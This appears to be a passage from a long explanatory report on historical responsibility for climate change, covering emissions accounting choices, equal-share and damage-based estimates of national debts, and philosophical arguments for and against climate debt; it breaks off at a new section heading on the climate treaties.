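Counting methane and nitrous oxide as well as CO2 raises India's contribution to warming by 110% and China's by 56%, but Germany's, Britain's and Japan's by less than 15%. More than 60% of India's methane warming comes from land use, which here includes cattle and rice. These land-use emissions are largely the kind that Shue wanted to treat separately because people need them to live.

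None of these figures includes sulphate pollution, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that including such particles lowers China's share from 11% to 8%. Including them is physically correct, but it counts a country's air pollution in its favour.

### When the count starts

Counting emissions from before 1850 would change little. Carbon Brief estimates that people released less than 4 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels between 1750 and 1850. Land clearing released about 93 billion tonnes, equal to nearly 4% of everything emitted since, and almost a quarter of those 93 billion tonnes came from China.

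A later start date matters far more. People took 107 years from 1850 to use the first quarter of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, but only 33 years to use the second. About half of the budget was left in 1990, and developing countries used a growing share of it. Evans and Viisainen (2024) estimate in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* that Annex I countries had caused 61% of cumulative CO2 emissions by 1992 and 52% by the end of 2024.

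The world's cumulative emissions rose from about 1,440 billion tonnes in 1992 to 2,607 billion in 2024. From the percentages above, Annex I countries had emitted about 880 billion tonnes by 1992 and 1,360 billion by 2024. They therefore emitted about 480 billion of the 1,170 billion tonnes released between the two dates, or 41%. Starting the count in 1992 instead of 1850 reduces their share by a fifth.

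The 2025 edition of Jones and colleagues' dataset, *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (2025), lets users start counting from either 1850 or 1991, and cites the UN climate convention as the reason for the later date. People who prefer a late start usually argue that governments could not have known better before then, which is a moral argument unrelated to the quality of the data.

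### Colonies, imports and people

Most emissions tables assign CO2 to the country where it was released, using today's borders. Emissions from teak that British companies cut in Burma in 1900 therefore count toward Myanmar's total. Carbon Brief recalculated the totals with all emissions under foreign rule assigned to the ruling power. Britain's total rose from 76 billion to 130 billion tonnes, with the largest additions from India, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Dutch total nearly tripled, mostly because of forest clearing in Indonesia. Africa's share of world emissions fell from 6.9% to 5.2%, about the same as Britain's, although Africa has 21 times as many people.

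Carbon Brief regards these figures as one extreme and the usual method as the other, with the truth somewhere between them. Colonial governments made many of the decisions about land and railways, but not all of them, and some forest would have been cleared anyway. The adjustment also helps Europe's former colonies less than one might expect. Many of them became independent before fossil fuel use grew rapidly, so most of the emissions removed from their totals are CO2 from cleared land. The biggest transfers of fossil emissions are within the former Soviet Union. Carbon Brief assigns the Soviet republics' emissions to Russia, which raises Russia's share to 9.3%.

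Trade raises a similar question of whether emissions from exported goods belong to the country that makes them, as in territorial accounting, or the country that buys them, as in consumption accounting. Exports accounted for as much as a quarter of China's annual emissions in the mid-2000s and account for about a tenth now. Assigning export emissions to the buyers lowers China's cumulative share by only one percentage point. The data begin in 1990, so this adjustment leaves out the period when Britain, Germany and the United States were the leading exporters of manufactured goods. Including that period would probably shift some emissions away from those countries.

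Adjusting for population changes the comparison between countries far more than adjusting for trade does. Evans and Viisainen divided each country's cumulative CO2 emissions by its population in 2024, which gave 1,570 tonnes per person for the United States, 682 for the EU and 227 for China. Evans puts the American figure at 25 times India's. With colonial emissions included, the Netherlands and the UK have the highest figures, at around 2,000 tonnes per person.

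These figures divide a country's past emissions, produced mostly by people who have since died, among the people alive now. A country whose population has doubled since it industrialised looks half as bad as one whose population has not grown, even if their factories and power stations were identical. The alternative is to add up each year's emissions per person. But this gives great weight to small populations that cleared a lot of forest, and New Zealand came first when Carbon Brief ranked countries this way in 2021 without adjusting for colonial rule. In *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, the data researcher Hannah Ritchie thinks that neither method fairly reflects people's impact today, and that not adjusting for population is better than adjusting for it badly. She accepts that unadjusted totals make populous countries look bad, but most readers can see why.

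Ritchie's warning is sensible if the figures are meant to describe how people behave. But the figures can also measure how much of a shared resource each country has used relative to its size, as Agarwal and Narain wanted to do with the sinks.

### Emissions above an equal share

Suppose the world can safely emit 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 in total and everyone has an equal claim to that amount. Country X has 20% of the world's people and has emitted 500 billion tonnes. Country Y has the other 80% and has emitted 300 billion tonnes.

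excess = country's emissions − total budget × country's share of population

X's share of the budget is 200 billion tonnes, and it has emitted 300 billion more than that. Y is entitled to 800 billion tonnes and has 500 billion left to emit. But the world has already emitted 800 billion tonnes, so only 200 billion remain in the budget. Y is short by the 300 billion tonnes that X emitted beyond its share. At a price of $100 a tonne, that excess is worth $30 trillion.

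The arithmetic is simple, but the result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | X's excess (billion tonnes) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 300 | $30 trillion |
| The count starts later, which leaves out 200 billion tonnes from X and 50 billion from Y | 150 | $15 trillion |
| X had 25% of the world's people on average over the period | 250 | $25 trillion |
| The safe budget is only 300 billion tonnes | 440 | $44 trillion |
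| The price is $200 a tonne | 300 | $60 trillion |

The late start leaves only 750 billion tonnes of the budget to share out, and X's share is 150 billion. With the budget of 300 billion tonnes, Y has also exceeded its share, by 60 billion, so under a stricter limit X and Y share the blame.

Some researchers divide up the world's actual emissions rather than a safe budget. *Estimating countries' additional carbon accountability for closing the mitigation gap* does this for 1990 to 2022, using each country's population over the whole period. In the example, X would be entitled to 20% of 800 billion tonnes, and its excess would be 340 billion. The excesses and unused shares always balance, so the result does not depend on anyone's view of how much warming is safe.

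The best-known use of the equal-share method is *Quantifying National Responsibility for Climate Breakdown* (2020), by the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel. Hickel set the safe limit at 350 parts per million of CO2, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s, and divided the carbon budget for that limit among countries by population. He counted only fossil CO2 from 1850 to 2015, and from 1970 onwards he assigned emissions to the countries where goods and services were consumed. He then added up the amounts by which countries had exceeded their shares. The United States was responsible for 40% of this excess, the EU (including the UK) for 29% and the Global North as a whole for 92%. India and China were both still within their shares in 2015, though Hickel expected China to exceed its share soon.

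The 92% is the North's share of excess emissions, but people often quote it as a share of all emissions. Hickel's figure for the Annex I countries is 90%, but they have caused about 62% of the warming from fossil CO2. The gap comes mostly from subtracting the fair shares. In the example above, X emitted 62.5% of the CO2 but caused 100% of the excess, because Y was still within its allowance. Agarwal and Narain's method had the same effect in 1991, reducing India's net emissions to zero.

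Leaving out land use also favours several Southern countries, particularly Brazil and Indonesia. Hickel's result is a fair measure of who has exceeded an equal share of a strict budget for fossil CO2, but it does not show that the North caused 92% of the warming.

Andrew Fanning and Hickel put a price on the excess in *Compensation for Atmospheric Appropriation* (2023). They studied 168 countries and used the carbon budget for 1.5°C, counting from 1960. In their main scenario, the North would use about three times its equal share of the budget and take half of the South's, even if every country reached net zero emissions by 2050. They valued the excess at $192 trillion by 2050, of which the United States would owe about $80 trillion. Countries that stayed within their shares would receive an average of $940 per person per year. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and China would together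 receive just over half of the money.

A large part of this bill is for emissions that had not yet happened when Fanning and Hickel wrote. The total also depends on carbon prices from models of how the world could stay within 1.5°C, and those prices rise steeply as the carbon budget runs out. They reflect the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, which may be far from the cost of the harm it does. Fanning and Hickel also tested two other start dates for counting emissions, and found that an earlier one would increase the North's excess while 1992 would reduce it.

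The main finding is more robust than the dollar figure. The United States is a debtor and India a creditor under any method that gives each person an equal claim and counts several decades of emissions. The calculation does not settle whether this is a debt in any moral sense.

### Damage traced to single countries

Equal shares measure how much of the atmosphere a country has used, but researchers can also try to estimate the harm its emissions caused. In *National Attribution of Historical Climate Damages* (2022), Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin of Dartmouth College first used a simple climate model to calculate how much cooler the world would have been without one country's emissions. They then used more detailed models to calculate the temperature difference in every other country. Finally, they used a statistical relationship between temperature and economic growth, estimated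 from past data, to calculate how much income each country had gained or lost.

Callahan and Mankin found that the five largest emitters (the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India) caused $6 trillion of income losses between 1990 and 2014. The United States and China were each responsible for more than $1.8 trillion, and the other three for more than $500 billion each. The American and Chinese figures are close partly because the two countries emitted similar amounts during those years. The gap would be wider if the count included America's earlier emissions.

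The losses fell mostly on hot, poor countries, while some cold, rich ones gained. By this estimate, American emissions cost Mexico about $80 billion, but Canada gained about $250 billion, because the economies of cold countries appear in the data to grow faster as they warm.

This method places India among the countries that have done the most damage because it has emitted a lot in total, whereas Fanning and Hickel's method makes it the largest creditor because its emissions are low for its population. Neither result is a mistake, since a country can stay well within an equal share of the atmosphere and still harm others with its emissions.

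Damage estimates are far less certain than emission shares, because the errors build up at each step and no longer cancel out. If losses rose in proportion to warming, the plausible range for the CO2 multiplier would by itself widen the $1.9 trillion estimate to a range of about $1.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

The economic step is weaker still. In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021), the economists Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 plausible versions of the statistical link between temperature and income. Many fitted the data about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. In the versions where temperature permanently affects growth, the estimated effect on world income in 2100 ranged from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. In those where it affects only the level of income, the estimates cluster around losses of 1% to 3%. The range for past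 damage is narrower, because past warming is smaller than the warming they considered for 2100, but it is still unclear which version is right.

Later studies have used the same method to measure other things. In *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin applied it to companies and counted only losses from extreme heat. They estimated that emissions linked to the oil company Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from 1991 to 2020.

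Marshall Burke, Mustafa Zahid and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Quantifying Climate Loss and Damage Consistent with a Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* that past emissions will do far more harm in future than they have done already. A payment for damage to date would therefore cover only a small part of the total harm from those emissions.

Income is also an incomplete measure of harm. Callahan and Mankin's 2022 estimates cover the effect of higher temperatures on economic output, so they leave out heatwave deaths and the land that small islands have lost to the sea. It seems safe to conclude that large emitters have caused large losses in poor countries, but not to give a single figure for what they owe.

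### Where the line between North and South no longer fits

In 1992, China's cumulative emissions were 41% of the EU's. By 2015 they had reached 80%. According to Evans and Viisainen, China overtook the EU's 27 current members in 2023, with 312 billion tonnes against 303 billion. Developing countries will probably account for most of the world's cumulative CO2 by about 2030. If methane and nitrous oxide are included, developing countries had already caused 53.5% of the warming by 2021.

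China's emissions per person since 1850, however, are a third of the EU's, and its total is still far below that of the United States, at 336 billion tonnes against 542 billion. Evans and Viisainen projected both countries' emissions from the policies their governments had announced by 2024 and found that China's total may never reach that of the United States.

Chinese scientists have emphasized this. Ding (2021), in *Realization of the Paris Agreement depends on adherence to the original spirit*, objected to American leaders blaming China at that year's COP when the United States led the world "in various indicators of carbon emissions". The United States did lead in cumulative emissions, but by then China had been the largest annual emitter for about fifteen years. China now emits about two and a half times as much fossil CO2 a year as the United States.

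The Gulf states are outside Annex I too, and they fit the usual picture of a developing country even less well. Evans lists Saudi Arabia among the 133 countries with the lowest cumulative emissions, which together have emitted less than the United States. At the 2024 COP, the Saudi delegation complained that developed countries had depleted the carbon budget.

But Saudi Arabia's cumulative total resembles a poor country's mainly because it has few people and industrialised late. It now emits roughly 20 tonnes of fossil CO2 per person a year and Qatar nearly 40, against about 14 in the United States. Territorial accounting also leaves out the CO2 from oil and gas that Gulf states sell, because it counts those emissions in the country that burns the fuel.

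India is the clearest case of a large country that still fits the old division. It has more people than any other country but has caused only 3% to 5% of the warming by the counts in the table. According to Carbon Brief, the Global Carbon Project expects India's fossil emissions to rise by 4.4% this year while emissions fall in China, the United States and the EU. At that rate India's emissions would double in about sixteen years, but its cumulative emissions per person would still be far below the American level by any measure.

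Emissions also vary widely within countries. Lucas Chancel, an economist at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, estimated in *Global Carbon Inequality over 1990–2019* (2022) that the top 10% of emitters caused 48% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and the bottom half 12%. Most of the inequality between individuals came from differences between countries in 1990, but by 2019, 63% of it came from differences within countries.

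The poorer half of Europeans emitted about 5 tonnes each in 2019, while the richest tenth of people in East Asia emitted almost 40 tonnes each. So a rule that charged every European more than every East Asian would charge many of the wrong people. But the poorer half of North Americans emitted nearly 10 tonnes each, about three times as much as the poorer half of East Asians, so nationality still matters a good deal.

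Chancel had no direct measurements of individuals' emissions, so he estimated them from data on income, wealth and trade. He attributed the emissions from new investment to the people who own the assets. Most of the emissions he attributed to the richest 1% come from these investments rather than from their flights, cars and houses. If a steel mill's emissions were attributed to the people who buy the steel instead of the mill's shareholders, the richest people's share would be smaller.

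## Does having caused more warming create a debt?

Emissions figures can show that one country has used more of the atmosphere than another, or done more damage, but concluding that it owes anyone anything also requires a moral rule for turning tonnes of CO2 into obligations. Bolivia put forward the best-known such rule in the climate talks. Philosophers and lawyers have defended others, some of which would require many of the same countries to pay similar amounts without treating the money as a debt.

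### Bolivia's two debts

In April 2009, eight months before the Copenhagen climate summit, the Bolivian government sent the UNFCCC a paper on what developed countries owed. Bolivia began the paper, *Commitments for Annex I Parties under paragraph 1(b)(i)*, by stating that these countries had less than a fifth of the world's people but had produced about three quarters of historical emissions. Bolivia's data covered fossil fuels and cement, and including land clearing would have lowered the developed countries' share of emissions.

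Bolivia split the climate debt into two parts. The "emissions debt" covers developed countries' use of more than their share of the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases, which left too little for countries that still needed to grow. The "adaptation debt" covers the harm that the resulting warming does in developing countries, such as droughts, floods and lost income.

Having less room to emit because others have overused the atmosphere is a separate loss from being harmed by warming. If several farms share a well, a farmer who pumps out most of the water leaves the others short. If his runoff also floods a neighbour's barn, returning the water will not repair the barn. Asking for payment for both losses is therefore double counting only if the charge for overuse is already based on the damage it causes.

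A country can also be a creditor when the debt is measured by equal shares but a debtor when it is measured by damage, as India is. Bolivia avoided this problem by naming developed countries as the only debtors and developing countries as the only creditors.

Bolivia, the leading advocate of climate debt, wanted developed countries to repay their emissions debt mostly in kind, by cutting their own emissions as far as technically possible and so leaving more room for other countries to emit. Where they could not cut enough, they would provide money and technology. Bolivia insisted that it was not asking for "economic handouts", but it justified only part of this money by past emissions, and the rest by developed countries' greater financial and technological capability.

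A later submission from Bolivia, *The Development of the Climate Justice Entity and Its Mechanisms*, estimates the emissions debt. It puts Annex I emissions between 1850 and 2008 at 878 billion tonnes of CO2, out of a world total of 1,214 billion. Subtracting these countries' equal share of 310 billion tonnes leaves a debt of 568 billion tonnes.

After the Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty, Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, held his own conference in Cochabamba in April 2010. The participants adopted a Peoples' Agreement, which Solón, Bolivia's UN ambassador, circulated to other governments in *Letter dated 7 May 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010). The participants kept the two debts and added more, arguing that developed countries should also pay for the development that others had forgone, open their borders to people displaced by climate change, and honour a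 wider debt to "Mother Earth". They wanted compensation but put more weight on what they called restorative justice, meaning action to make people and other living things whole.

The Cochabamba participants asked developed countries for at least 6% of their GDP a year, on top of existing aid and without conditions. During the Copenhagen summit, Bolivia (2009) had proposed at least 3% of national income for adaptation. Neither text derives its percentage from the size of the debt. The Cochabamba participants argued that 6% was affordable because rich countries spent about as much on defence. These figures look more like opening demands in a negotiation than the result of the subtraction above.

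### Splitting a bill of 100

Bolivia's idea of an emissions debt applies the polluter pays principle, which holds that those who caused a problem should bear the cost in proportion to their contribution. Henry Shue defended a version of this principle in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). He argued that a country that has imposed costs on others without their consent should later carry an extra burden at least as large as the advantage it took, and compared this to teaching children to clean up their own mess. In *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000), the economist Eric Neumayer proposed a formula for a country's "historical emission debt" that compares its past emissions with an equal share per person.

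The ability-to-pay principle assigns the cost to those who can best afford it, whatever they did in the past. Its main philosophical defender is Simon Caney, though he does not rely on it alone. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), he argued that the polluter-pays principle leaves part of the cost uncovered because some polluters have died, others could not have known the harm they were doing, and others are too poor to pay. He thought the rich should cover the rest, especially those whose wealth came from injustice.

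Suppose three countries have to share a climate bill of 100. Country K industrialised early and is still rich. Country L became rich recently and has emitted little. Country M built heavy industry long ago, but its economy has since declined.

| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past emissions | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of ability to pay | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Bill under polluter pays | 60 | 10 | 30 |
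| Bill under ability to pay | 50 | 30 | 20 |

K pays the most under both rules. Switching from polluter pays to ability to pay triples L's payment and cuts M's by a third, so L and M have far more reason than K to argue about the rule.

Negotiators can also use different rules for different costs. Vanderheiden's *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* sets historical emissions aside when dividing the cost of mitigation but makes them central to the cost of adaptation, because paying for adaptation is closer to repairing an injury. If the countries split 60 of the bill, for mitigation, by ability to pay and the other 40, for adaptation, by past emissions, K would pay 54, L 22 and M 24.

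### Who gained, and how much?

Under the remaining rule, beneficiary pays, a country owes in proportion to what it gained from the emissions, whether or not it did anything wrong. The political theorist Edward Page defended the rule in *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012), arguing that states should give up wealth that unjustly enriched them to help pay for climate policy. The rule is appealing because it covers people who inherited factories, railways and universities built with money from coal.

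But the table above does not contain enough information to apply it. A country's gain is the difference between what it has now and what it would have had without the emissions, and nobody can observe the second number. Suppose that incomes in K, L and M are now 500, 300 and 200. One economist thinks that without industrialisation every country would have half its present income. Another thinks that L, which sells oil, gets nearly all its income from other countries' demand for fuel, and that M retains almost no benefit from its steelworks.

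| | K | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income now | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Income without industrialisation, first guess | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Bill on that guess | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Income without industrialisation, second guess | 250 | 60 | 190 |
| Bill on that guess | 50 | 48 | 2 |

Beneficiary pays may be a good reason to charge someone, but it is a poor way to decide how much. M's bill is ten times as high under one guess as under the other. A government could avoid guessing by assuming that countries gained in proportion to their emissions, but the bills would then be the same as under polluter pays. If it assumed that they gained in proportion to their present income, the bills would be the same as under ability to pay, as they happen to be under the first guess.

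### One index for responsibility and capacity

The convention mentions both responsibilities and capabilities. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict, researchers at the campaigning organisation EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute, tried to combine the two in a single number. They published the full version of their framework, Greenhouse Development Rights, in 2007. Earlier proposals, such as Agarwal and Narain's, gave people equal rights to emit. The four researchers thought rich countries had used up too much of the atmosphere for equal rights to help the poor much, so they gave people a right to reach a decent standard of living before they had to share the cost.

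They set this development threshold at $7,500 per person a year, adjusted for local prices, which is about $20 a day. Below that level, neither a person's income nor the emissions from that person's consumption count. For each country they then calculated:

responsibility = its share of the world's countable emissions since 1990

capacity = its share of the world's income above the threshold

index = (responsibility + capacity) ÷ 2

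If the percentages for K, L and M already leave out everything below the threshold, the index gives bills of 55, 20 and 25.

The threshold matters because incomes are unequal within countries. Take two countries with ten people each and a total income of $70,000. If everyone earns $7,000, nobody is above the threshold and the country has no capacity. If nine people earn $4,000 and one earns $34,000, the country has the same average income but a capacity of $26,500, the part of the richest person's income above the threshold. This answers an objection to both polluter pays and ability to pay, that rich people in poor countries can avoid contributing because their neighbours are poor.

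The framework shares out the "mitigation gap", the difference between where the world's emissions are heading and where they need to be. If the gap is 20 billion tonnes and K's index is 55%, K has to deliver cuts of 11 billion. If K's own emissions were heading for only 9 billion tonnes, even cutting them to zero would leave it 2 billion short, and it would have to pay for the remaining cuts in other countries. The researchers expected Northern countries' obligations typically to exceed their entire domestic emissions by 2030. These countries would then have to pay for cuts in the South, without anyone having to call the payments compensation.

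In the standard version for 2010, the United States had 32% of the obligation, the EU 25%, Japan 7.4%, China 6.6% and India 0.8%. China's share would be much higher now, because its emissions since 1990 and the number of its people above the threshold have both grown quickly. The shares also depend on choices the researchers left open to negotiation, including the threshold, the start date and the equal weighting of responsibility and capacity. Giving responsibility three times the weight of capacity, for example, would lower L's bill from 20 to 15. The framework makes these choices visible, but a government that dislikes its share can still dispute them.

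### People who did not know

Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator at Copenhagen, made the best-known official rejection of climate debt. He acknowledged his country's historical role in putting emissions in the atmosphere but "categorically" rejected guilt or reparations. He said people had been "blissfully ignorant" of the greenhouse effect for most of the time since the Industrial Revolution.

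Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Global Warming and Social Justice*, made the legal version of this argument. They were criticising an appeal to corrective justice, the idea that someone who wrongfully harms another person must repair the harm. They pointed out that corrective justice ordinarily requires at least negligence, the weakest form of fault, and argued that emitting could not have been negligent before scientists had agreed that it was dangerous and the public had heard about the danger.

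Modern research on global warming began before the 1970s. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a doubling of CO2 would warm the planet, and scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson about rising CO2 in 1965. But Arrhenius thought a warmer climate might be pleasant, and a warning in a scientific report doesn't amount to public knowledge. Ignorance therefore seems a fair excuse for emissions in the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth.

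Ignorance stops being an excuse at some point, and many writers choose 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report. Annex I countries have released about 35% of their cumulative CO2 since 1992, so even if all their earlier emissions were excused, they would still be responsible for a large amount.

Ignorance of the harm may remove the blame for early emissions without removing the duty to pay for them. Solón told Stern that Bolivia was assigning responsibility, not guilt, and added, "if you break it, you buy it". Pickering and Barry (2012), in *On the concept of climate debt*, thought this a poor comparison, because a shopper accepts the shop's terms by walking in. They preferred the example of a bank that credits the wrong account. The account holder must return the money even if she did nothing wrong and never noticed. This comparison also has a weakness, because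 the bank's records show whose money it was, but no rule in 1900 gave anyone a share of the atmosphere.

Pickering and Barry are more persuasive with their example of a fire that starts by accident on one person's land and burns down the house next door. Nobody is at fault, but somebody has to bear the loss, and it would be odd to leave all of it with the neighbour, who did nothing to cause the fire. Pickering and Barry suggest splitting the loss between the two, and perhaps with richer third parties. On this reasoning, ignorance reduces what the North owes for its early emissions but doesn't cancel the debt.

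Posner and Sunstein doubted that emissions are negligent even now. Economists define negligence as failing to take a precaution that is worth its cost. Using a carbon price of $35 a ton, they calculated that a car's contribution to warming costs about 10 cents per gallon of petrol, so a trip is negligent only if the driver values it at less than the cost of the warming it causes. They added that one country's cuts achieve almost nothing if most other people do not cut back, so failing to make those cuts cannot be negligent.

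This last step fails in the four-country game, where a cut costs one country 5 and is worth 8 to the four together, whether or not the others cut. If negligence counts harm to everyone, refusing to cut is therefore always negligent. Posner and Sunstein's conclusion holds only if the benefits disappear, for instance because factories move to countries without emissions limits. The American environmental lawyer Farber (2012) replied similarly in *Climate Justice* that every tonne adds some harm, and that a small percentage of an enormous harm can still be large. He compared countries to two people who carelessly start separate fires that merge and destroy a house. Courts hold both liable, even though each could say that the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

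### People who have died

Much of the CO2 in the air comes from people who are no longer alive. Posner and Sunstein argued that the dead cannot pay and that charging living Americans is unfair because they are not the wrongdoers. This objection gets weaker every year. About 45% of the CO2 emitted since 1850 was released after 1992, and many of the people who released it are still alive. The objection still applies to the emissions of 1900, and defenders of climate debt have answered it in two ways.

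One answer is that countries outlive their citizens. According to TWN's *Bonn Update No. 9*, Shue told negotiators before the Copenhagen summit that continuing nations have continuing responsibilities. Governments already accept this for loans, and pay interest on bonds that an earlier generation sold. Pickering and Barry add that treating environmental damage the same way has a practical benefit, because a country that expects its descendants to pay for long-term harm has more reason to be careful. This is a good argument for holding countries to account from now on, but it can't change past behaviour. Emissions also differ from bonds because a government that sells a bond promises to repay it.

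The other answer relies on the beneficiary-pays principle. If a mother gives her daughter a car and it turns out to be stolen, the daughter has to return it, even though she didn't steal it. Similarly, people in rich countries live off wealth that their ancestors built by overusing the atmosphere. Prospect's *Is there a philosophical case for climate compensation* rejects the comparison, because industrialisation involved no obvious theft at the start and left no stolen object to return.

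Posner and Sunstein raised further doubts about the gains. Many Americans descend from recent immigrants or inherited nothing, though they may still benefit from living in a richer country. People elsewhere have also benefited from American medicine, machines and other inventions, and a fair account would have to subtract those gains. That would require knowing what India would look like today if the United States had emitted a tenth as much. Shue answered that poor countries did gain something from industrialisation, but by and large not a fair share. He is probably right, but his answer doesn't provide an estimate of the net gain.

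Caney has pointed out another problem with appealing to the gains from industrialisation. Without industrialisation, people would have moved, met and married differently, and almost nobody now alive would have been born. It is hard to say that industrialisation made someone better off if she would not have existed without it. The problem is less serious for countries, since Britain would probably still have existed, and this is one reason people keep returning to nations when they make the argument.

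### Can a nation owe anything?

Posner and Sunstein objected that the United States is not a person and that its government can pay only with taxpayers' money, though some taxpayers opposed its policies or emitted very little. Eric Posner and David Weisbach developed the argument in *Climate Change Justice* (2010), which is partly based on articles by Posner and Sunstein. In a passage that Farber quotes, they call it "highly unappealing" to treat states as moral agents, because mainstream philosophy, criminal law and the law of accidents reject collective responsibility.

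Farber replied that Posner and Weisbach had confused punishment with compensation. It would be wrong to jail a whole population for its government's crimes, but states often pay for damage their governments have done. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission made Iraq pay for the harm it had caused in Kuwait, including environmental harm. Iraq finished paying in 2022, nearly two decades after the government that ordered the invasion fell. Farber also pointed out that Posner and Weisbach had used the idea they rejected. Elsewhere in the book, they wrote that it is unethical for a nation to free-ride on a climate treaty and that wealthy nations have an ethical obligation to help the poor.

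The Iraqi case shows that a nation can carry a debt across a change of government, but it is unusual for a nation to be made to pay one. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council took the money from its oil revenue. The complaint about innocent taxpayers is more serious, but it applies to pensions, bond payments and most other government spending. A government can address it at home by taxing rich and high-emitting people more, and Greenhouse Development Rights addresses part of it between countries by not counting people below the threshold.

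### Help the poor, and forget about blame

The Chicago lawyers Posner and Sunstein supported a climate treaty and wanted rich people in rich countries to give far more to the world's poor, but they thought cutting emissions was a clumsy way to help. They argued that emission cuts help people in the future, who will probably be richer than the poor of today. The cuts also provide help in the form of less warming, when a villager in India might prefer a clinic or cash. And they help some rich people while costing some poor ones. On the estimates they used, warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but it would cost western Europe 2.8% and China only 0.2%. They concluded that rich countries should send money if the aim is redistribution.

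Farber called this the "fallacy of the hypothetical alternative", because it rejects a plan that some governments might adopt in favour of a better one that none will. Nobody was proposing cash transfers on that scale, and Posner and Weisbach admitted that aid often fails to reach the poor. Farber also questioned what counts as redistribution. Posner and Weisbach started from the treaty that is most efficient in money terms, and by that measure a film star's beach house may count for more than a whole village in Bangladesh. A treaty that gave the villagers' losses more weight would count as redistribution only when compared with the efficient treaty.

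A simpler reply is that the objection concerns how best to help the poor, so it bears on ability to pay but has little bearing on a debt. A man who owes his neighbour $100 can't refuse to pay because the money would do more good elsewhere, or because the neighbour is richer than some people in the next town. Debtors also normally pay in cash, which creditors spend as they like. Bolivia and the Chicago lawyers were closer on this point than either side seemed to notice. The participants at Cochabamba wanted the money without conditions, and Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Justice and Climate Change*, preferred targeted help with adaptation to giving poor countries generous emission permits.

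Sunstein has since moved somewhat towards the other side. In his 2025 essay *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, adapted from his book *Climate Justice*, he still sees problems with the arguments from past harm and from wealth, but calls them "more right than wrong" and adds that "rough justice is still justice". Posner and Weisbach had also allowed that a rough-justice argument for compensation might work, though they thought its premises questionable. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much rich countries should pay and whether to settle that in a treaty.

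### Is "debt" the right word?

Pickering and Barry agreed with Bolivia that the idea of a climate debt makes sense. They thought the debtors should be identified more carefully, as the people or groups that have exceeded a fair share of emissions, wherever they live. But they advised negotiators not to use the term. Without reasonably accurate estimates, they argued, a claim of debt sounds like a grievance. They also argued that it divides the world into two camps when a climate treaty needs nearly everyone's agreement, and that it draws attention to old emissions when countries must also share out future ones.

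Pickering and Barry borrowed a distinction from the political theorist John Dryzek between "bonding" rhetoric, which rallies people who already agree, and "bridging" rhetoric, which can win over people who don't. Talk of climate debt is very good at rallying supporters, probably in large part because it reverses the familiar story in which poor countries owe money to rich ones. As Stern's answer suggests, it does little to persuade a government that associates "debt" with reparations for slavery. Many developing countries, including small islands with a great deal to lose, have avoided the term. Pickering and Barry prefer to talk about a shared carbon budget.

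Their advice depends on a prediction about how negotiators will react, and they offer little evidence for it beyond a few statements like Stern's. They also admit that their objections are not decisive. A budget does not avoid the quarrel for long, because someone will soon ask who used most of it. Whether a payment is called aid or a debt also matters to the recipient, because a donor can attach conditions that a debtor can't.

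In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argued that slavery and colonialism built a world order that still gives advantages to some places and exposes others to danger, and that climate change will make this pattern worse. He sees reparations as a project of building a just world, rather than putting people back where they would have been without the injustice. The past still matters in his view, because those who inherited the advantages should bear more of the burden of building that world. His proposals include unconditional cash transfers and much larger climate funding.

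His approach avoids the question of what India would look like if Americans had burned less coal, because it doesn't require anyone to restore that India. It also answers the complaint that debt is only about the past. Its disadvantage is that it gives no figure. A country could in principle clear a debt of 568 billion tonnes, but it is much harder to say when a country has done its part in building a just world.

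### What holds under every rule

K paid at least half the bill in every version above, so some conclusions do not depend on the choice of rule. The countries most like K are the United States and the older industrial states of western Europe. The United States has the largest cumulative emissions and, in the 2010 figures, the largest obligation under Greenhouse Development Rights.

The poorest countries should pay almost nothing under any of the rules. Chad did little to cause the warming, gained little from industrialisation and has little to spend. So none of the rules would leave each country to bear the cost of whatever damage it suffers. The objections about ignorance, death and nationhood do not justify that outcome either, because even if they excuse Americans from paying, they give no reason to charge Chadians.

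The amount owed does depend on the rule. So does the position of the countries in between, such as Qatar, which resembles L, and Russia, which resembles M.

In 1999 Shue observed that his different arguments about fairness all led to the conclusion that the rich industrial countries should pay. This was because most large past emitters were also rich at the time. China has since overtaken the EU in cumulative emissions while remaining much poorer per person, so the arguments no longer all lead to the same conclusion about China.

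## How did the principle shape the climate treaties?

Governments have never used a formula like Greenhouse Development Rights to share out emission cuts, and have applied CBDR more crudely. In the 1990s they gave binding emission targets only to the Annex I countries. Since 2015 every country has chosen its own target, and the old division survives mainly in the duty to provide money. Developing countries got much of what they asked for in the first period and less in the second. China's fast-growing emissions weakened their case, and they did not all want the same things.

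### The Berlin Mandate

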